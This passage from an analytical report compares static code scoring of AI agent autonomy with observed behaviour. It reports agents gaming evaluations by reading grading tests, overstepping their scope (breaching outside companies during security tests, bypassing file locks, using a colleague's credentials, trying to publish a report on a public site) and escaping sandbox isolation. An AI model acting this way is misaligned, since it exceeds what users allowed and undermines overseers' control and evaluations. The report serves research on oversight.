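The team tested a prototype on one MCP server in three scenarios: setting up a project, working on confidential code and publishing a project to GitHub. Each scenario had one version with only intended effects and another with an unwanted effect, such as publishing a secret key. They recorded sessions with Claude models and replayed them under four kinds of protection.

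| Protection | Intended versions allowed | Unwanted versions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| One sandbox around the whole server | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Static analysis only | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Static analysis and a sandbox for each operation | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The results show that the combination can work, but not how often, because they come from only three scenarios, all chosen by the method's developers. The server was written in Rust, whose strict rules make code easier to analyse than Python or JavaScript. Adam and colleagues expect more false alarms in those languages. Their analysis also can't follow what happens inside shell commands, databases or web services.

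The method partly answers three of the four questions: what a tool can do, which operations are sandboxed, and whether the code passes on the limits correctly. It doesn't show what a credential permits. The prototype controls web access by domain name, so it can't distinguish reading a social media post from publishing one on the same site. Similarly, a mail tool would have the same synopsis whether it used the law firm's read-only token or the shop's administrator token.

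The client also needs to know that the server is running the analyzed code. Adam and colleagues propose remote attestation, in which trusted hardware provides evidence of which program is running. Without this, a server could send the synopsis of a safe version while running a different one. In their search for endless loops, Hou and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that an agent's code, configuration and tool definitions are fixed before deployment. That assumption may not hold for tools that an outside company hosts.

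### When the stated isolation was wrong

In 2026, two leading AI developers found that their test environments were less isolated than they had assumed. Both incidents happened during cybersecurity evaluations, where the developers had strong reasons to get the isolation right.

Anthropic disclosed the first three of its four cases on 30 July. Anthropic told Claude in the prompts that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines, run by the outside testing company Irregular, had live access. Neither company knew this until Anthropic's additional monitoring detected it in July, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). Kumari's *Anthropic says its AI models breached three companies during security tests* reports that Anthropic also attributed the error to a misunderstanding with its testing partner.

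Hamit (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the earliest of these incidents took place in April and that Anthropic found all three on 24 July. The company could therefore have had an incorrect description of its own test environment for about three months. Someone who assessed the environment from the prompts would have recorded that it had no internet access, but might have found the error by reading the machines' network settings, which supports inspecting infrastructure files.

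Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Network isolation could also have been missing in many of the uneventful runs, because a machine with an open internet connection has no network boundary even if the model never uses the connection.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the internet and the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, from an environment that OpenAI had assumed was isolated. The cause was a then-unknown weakness. Reading the settings might not have helped, because they could all have been as OpenAI intended.

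In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published an investigation of the same incident. It found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Isolating an agent from the internet is different from isolating it from other agents, and the label "sandboxed" alone doesn't show which kind of isolation someone has checked. The same applies to the sandboxes recorded in the AI Agent Index, since documentation alone can't show that either kind works.

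Testing a boundary doesn't always require running the agent. The law firm could start the assistant's container without connecting the model, run a harmless program that tries to contact an outside address, and check that the connection fails. It could likewise try to send a test message with the assistant's token, and repeat both checks whenever someone changes the settings. The connection test would probably have revealed the open internet access in Anthropic's evaluations, but it could have missed the unknown weakness in OpenAI's.

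## How static measures compare with observed use

Checking an agent's token and network connection shows what it could do in one installation, but someone has to observe the agent to find out what it actually does. Cihon and colleagues accept that code inspection can't replace observation and misses emergent behaviour, interaction with users, hidden dependencies and feedback from the environment.

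### Four things the code doesn't show

Emergent behaviour is behaviour that nobody wrote into the code and that appears only in certain circumstances. In *AgentSpy* (2026), a study of how to make agents' actions visible, two assessors looked for activity unrelated to the assigned task. The agent read the test files that would grade its work in six tasks, all of them run on DeepSeek V4 Flash. A rater could see from the code that the agent can read files, but not that it would read the tests when running on this particular model.

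An agent adapts to what users tell it, and someone reading its code would not see those instructions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer on behalf of simulated users. On tasks that required an action, agents asked the user a question in 78% of cases where the user wanted to review the action first, but in only 16% of cases where the user told them to act.

An agent's behaviour can depend in hidden ways on whether an outside service is working. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case from the company's own use of its coding agent. Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive and, when that failed, tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the second attempt. The code might show that the agent could reach both places, but not that a failed upload to one would lead it to try the other.

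Feedback occurs when an agent's actions change the conditions it later works under. When Claude Code asks for permission to run a command, the user can add a standing rule that allows similar commands, and Claude Code then asks less often. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written at least one by hand, and the share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of the rules allow any Python or JavaScript program, which in practice permits almost any command. A user who has used Claude Code for months may therefore have a much more autonomous agent than a new user, even though both run the same code.

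### How long Claude Code works alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analyses millions of interactions from Claude Code and from agents that customers build on Anthropic's API. Anthropic can follow Claude Code sessions from start to finish. For the customers' agents, it sees individual tool calls but can't reliably link them into sessions. To protect privacy, Claude classified the records and the researchers worked with the aggregated results.

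The study measures the length of each turn, which starts when Claude begins working and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median length was about 45 seconds and barely changed over several months. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

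The increase in turn length was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models. Anthropic suggests that users came to trust the product and gave it more ambitious work, and that the product improved. Turn length is only a rough measure of autonomy. A faster model finishes the same work in a shorter turn, and the mix of users was changing too, since their number doubled between January and mid-February.

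Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

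That interpretation is plausible, but the data don't establish it. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting from the start, and they may take on harder tasks that need more correction. Users also interrupt for different reasons. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing context or a correction, and in 17% Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

Claude's own pauses would be even harder to predict from the code. Claude most often paused to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of pauses). Only 11% of pauses were to get approval or confirmation before an action, so a measure that counted approval steps would miss most of the times Claude consulted someone.

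### How risky the actions were

Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its API. Claude rated each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and the researchers averaged the ratings over groups of similar actions.

| Group of actions | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals API keys inside ordinary features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
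| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Monitoring email and alerting staff to urgent messages | 1.7 | 7.5 |
| Routine checks on the health of a system | 1.1 | 8.0 |

The table supports Cihon and colleagues' decision to score impact and oversight separately, because an agent can work alone on harmless tasks or under close direction on dangerous ones. Anthropic suspects that many of the riskiest groups, including the one in the first row, come from security evaluations, and it can't tell whether the trades took place.

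Most actions were low-risk. About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Human involvement was less common on complex tasks (67%) than on the simplest ones (87%). The figures for human involvement are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified it where there was none.

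The 0.8% is a share of tool calls, so it doesn't show how many agents can take irreversible actions. An assistant that searches a mailbox 200 times and sends one email contributes one irreversible call out of 201. A static measure would record that the assistant can send email, however rarely it does.

### One product, many degrees of autonomy

At the time of the February study, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. A rater who scored this default would have placed it near the bottom of the pilot's human-in-the-loop scale, but between a fifth and two-fifths of sessions ran with no manual approval. Claude Code's users often changed its defaults, whereas Cihon and colleagues concluded that developers mostly kept AutoGen's.

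People also vary in how they divide work with Claude. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of the decisions about how to do it. A prompt set off about five actions when the user knew little about the task and about twelve when the user was an expert. The gap remained among sessions with the same kind of work and similar value. It reflects how people used the product, so it can't be measured from the code.

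From 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most of its non-enterprise plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In auto mode, an automated classifier checks each action and blocks those it classifies as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. The AI Agent Index's entry for Claude Code predates this change.

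Anthropic justified the change with evidence that manual approval had become a formality for many users. Users approved 97% of permission prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. The company also hired 1,053 testers and showed each of them one clearly dangerous command among the ordinary prompts. The testers blocked it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in the result. Real users might also do better than the testers, who weren't protecting their own projects.

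If the figures are even roughly right, they make the human-in-the-loop score harder to interpret. Moving from manual approval to auto mode raises an agent's decision autonomy because fewer actions wait for a person, but it may also stop more harmful commands. A high autonomy score therefore doesn't establish that an agent is less safe than one whose users approve every request.

### Changing the model but not the code

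If the email assistant's developer edited one line of the configuration to use a different model, the five scores from the AutoGen flags would stay the same, because none of them depends on the model.

Models given the same way to involve a human can differ widely in how often they use it. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), Gulati, Gupta and colleagues gave three models the same tool for asking the user a question and ran 100 sessions with each on office tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least once in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. A static reading would show the same question tool in all 300 sessions.

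Newer models also differ in how often they ask clarifying questions. On the information tasks in *PersonaCUABench*, GPT-6 Astra asked one in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model exceeded 5%. Asking more doesn't necessarily give the user more control. Across all models and tasks, 53% of the questions were about something the user had already stated, and only 24% were about something the user had left out.

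In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied both the agent product and the model. They built 500 scenarios in which the user makes a harmless request and the agent could do more than the user asked. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains rubbish and the only copy of a set of passwords. The table shows how often each combination of product and model took at least one action outside the scope of the request.

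| Agent product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

In Claude Code, replacing MiniMax-M2.7 with Sonnet 4.6 more than doubled the rate. The product's design also made a difference. OpenHands, which asks the user whether to continue, had the lowest rate with every model.

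A static score can't be corrected by adding a fixed amount for each model, because the models rank differently from one agent to another. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped more often than any other model in Claude Code and less often than any other in Codex CLI. Even identifying the model can be difficult. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a survey of coding agents' source code, notes that Codex CLI sends work to four models.

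The effect of a written restriction also depends on the model. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, ran three models in the same simplified imitation of Claude Code. In one situation, the agent needed to edit a locked file. When the project's `CLAUDE.md` file explicitly banned bypassing the lock, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing so entirely, but Kimi K3 still did sometimes. A rater who counted the ban as a limit on the agent would have been wrong about Kimi K3.

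### What run-time measures miss

Observation has the opposite weakness from code inspection, because it covers only what happened while someone was recording. Suppose the email assistant deletes a whole mailbox in one run out of every thousand. A test of 100 runs would have about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of containing no deletion, whereas someone reading the code could find the delete function in minutes.

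If *n* independent runs contain no instance of an action, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Gemini 3 Flash asked no questions in 100 sessions, so it could still ask questions in as many as about 3% of sessions. That limit applies only to similar tasks, because the 100 sessions were variations on seven tasks.

The choice of test situations can change the result far more than chance does. In Lim and Neo's 900 audits, the rate of overstepping ranged from 1% to 94%, depending on the model and the situation. The three models' average overstepping scores were nearly identical, at 1.38 to 1.53 on a scale from 1 to 10. But each model was the worst in a different situation: DeepSeek V4 Pro at using a colleague's credentials, GPT-5.6 Terra at bypassing file locks, and Kimi K3 at treating questions as instructions.

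Small changes in a test's wording also affect its results. Qu and colleagues ran 76 paired scenarios in Claude Code, with and without a paragraph stating what the user had authorised. With GLM-4.6, removing the paragraph raised the rate of overstepping from 0% to 17.1%. When the researchers also varied other features of the scenarios at random, the effect shrank to 2.6 percentage points. A single run-time figure can therefore depend as much on the test writer's choices as on the agent.

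Models may also behave differently if they recognise a test. Lim and Neo tried to prevent this by starting from real coding sessions and having another model continue them. When a judge compared these audits with other real sessions, the judge chose the audit as the real one 42% of the time. The rate was 43% for the genuine sessions the audits came from and 29% for scenarios built from scratch. The agent voiced some suspicion that the situation was artificial in 5 of the 900 audits, but a model could notice a test without mentioning it.

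Data from real use avoid the problem of artificial tasks, but usually only the provider has them. Anthropic can't see agents that run on other companies' models, or any review a customer applies to the model's output. Its June study also excludes non-interactive sessions, which Anthropic calls a substantial share of activity. Those sessions may have no person present for the agent to ask, so the study leaves out some of the most autonomous use.

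Incident records are more public but more selective. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) codes the authority an agent exercised during an event, not the maximum its maker advertises. For example, it classes the Replit coding agent as semi-autonomous because the agent issued several consequential commands without separate approval, but within a task the user had delegated. This is a clear way to record exercised autonomy after something goes wrong, but it can't show how the agent behaves in the many runs that nobody reports.

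### Has anyone compared the two?

Cihon and colleagues proposed comparing code-inspection scores with run-time tests of the same systems. No published study appears to have done this for autonomy. The closest comparisons are about quality, and their results aren't encouraging.

*Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026) compares static scores for 62 agent skills with how much each skill improved results in live runs. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was −0.02 for a structural check and −0.03 for a language model's assessment. *AgentSWE* (2026) grades the source code of agents built by other AI systems. Five agents for one security task scored between 30 and 45 out of 100 on the static assessment, but either 0 or 14 when the researchers ran them on unseen tests.

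Autonomy may be easier to predict than quality, since a setting such as `human_input_mode` directly controls whether the program waits for a person. The low rates for OpenHands are consistent with this. But Qu and colleagues compared only four products, which differ in many other ways, and they left out OpenHands runs that timed out. They also didn't score the products' autonomy.

### A study that could test the scores

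This study could use the same kind of sample as a test of rater agreement, provided it included about 200 working AutoGen 0.2 or AG2 applications. The 95% confidence interval for each correlation extended about 0.25 in either direction with 62 skills, and would extend about 0.14 with 200 applications. Running ten tasks per application with each of three models would take 6,000 runs, about as many as Gulati and colleagues carried out. Getting 200 unfamiliar applications to work would probably take more effort than running them.

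Two raters would score the five attributes before seeing any runs, using the installed version's defaults for missing settings. The tasks would suit each application's purpose and take place in simulated services, with at least one consequential action in each task, such as sending, deleting or paying. A simulated user would answer questions and approve reasonable requests, but would never volunteer information. The researchers would then test each attribute against its own outcome:

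| Attribute | What to record | Result that would count against the score |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | The kinds of action that occur | A "conversation only" application runs a program or changes a file |
| Environment | The files and network addresses the application reaches | A "constrained" application reaches the open internet |
| Orchestration | The number of actions between human decisions | Applications with no limit run no longer than those with one |
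| Human-in-the-loop | The share of consequential actions that nobody approved | An application that "always consults" acts without asking, or the share is similar at all three levels |
| Observability | Whether test users can tell what the application did | Users with a dashboard do no better than users without one |

The lower levels for actions, environment and human-in-the-loop rule out certain behaviour, so one clear counterexample in observed use proves that the application's score is wrong, even as a measure of designed autonomy. The environment score would probably fail this way, because its flag gives the lowest level to a Docker container with open internet access. The higher levels only permit behaviour, so if an application at the higher level acts cautiously, its score may still describe the design correctly, but it is a poor guide to exercised autonomy.

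The researchers should also decide in advance how large a difference would make a score useful. One reasonable standard is that moving up a level should change behaviour more than replacing the model does. Suppose applications at the middle level for human involvement take 30% of consequential actions without approval, those at the higher level take 80%, and changing the model typically shifts the share by 10 points. The score is then informative. If the levels instead differed by 10 points and changing the model shifted the share by 40, a buyer would learn more from knowing which model an application uses than from knowing its score.

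Applications at different levels also differ in purpose and quality, so a correlation alone wouldn't show that the setting caused the behaviour. The researchers could copy perhaps 30 of the applications, change only `human_input_mode` or the limit on replies, and run the same tasks with the same model. This would also reveal settings that make no practical difference, such as a limit of 100 replies on a task that takes six.

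The simulated user would read every request with the same attention, so it would not show whether real users become less careful during a session. In Anthropic's experiment, testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A second stage could therefore follow some of the applications in organisations that agree to take part, and record how often staff reject or change what the agent proposes, including errors that the researchers have planted.
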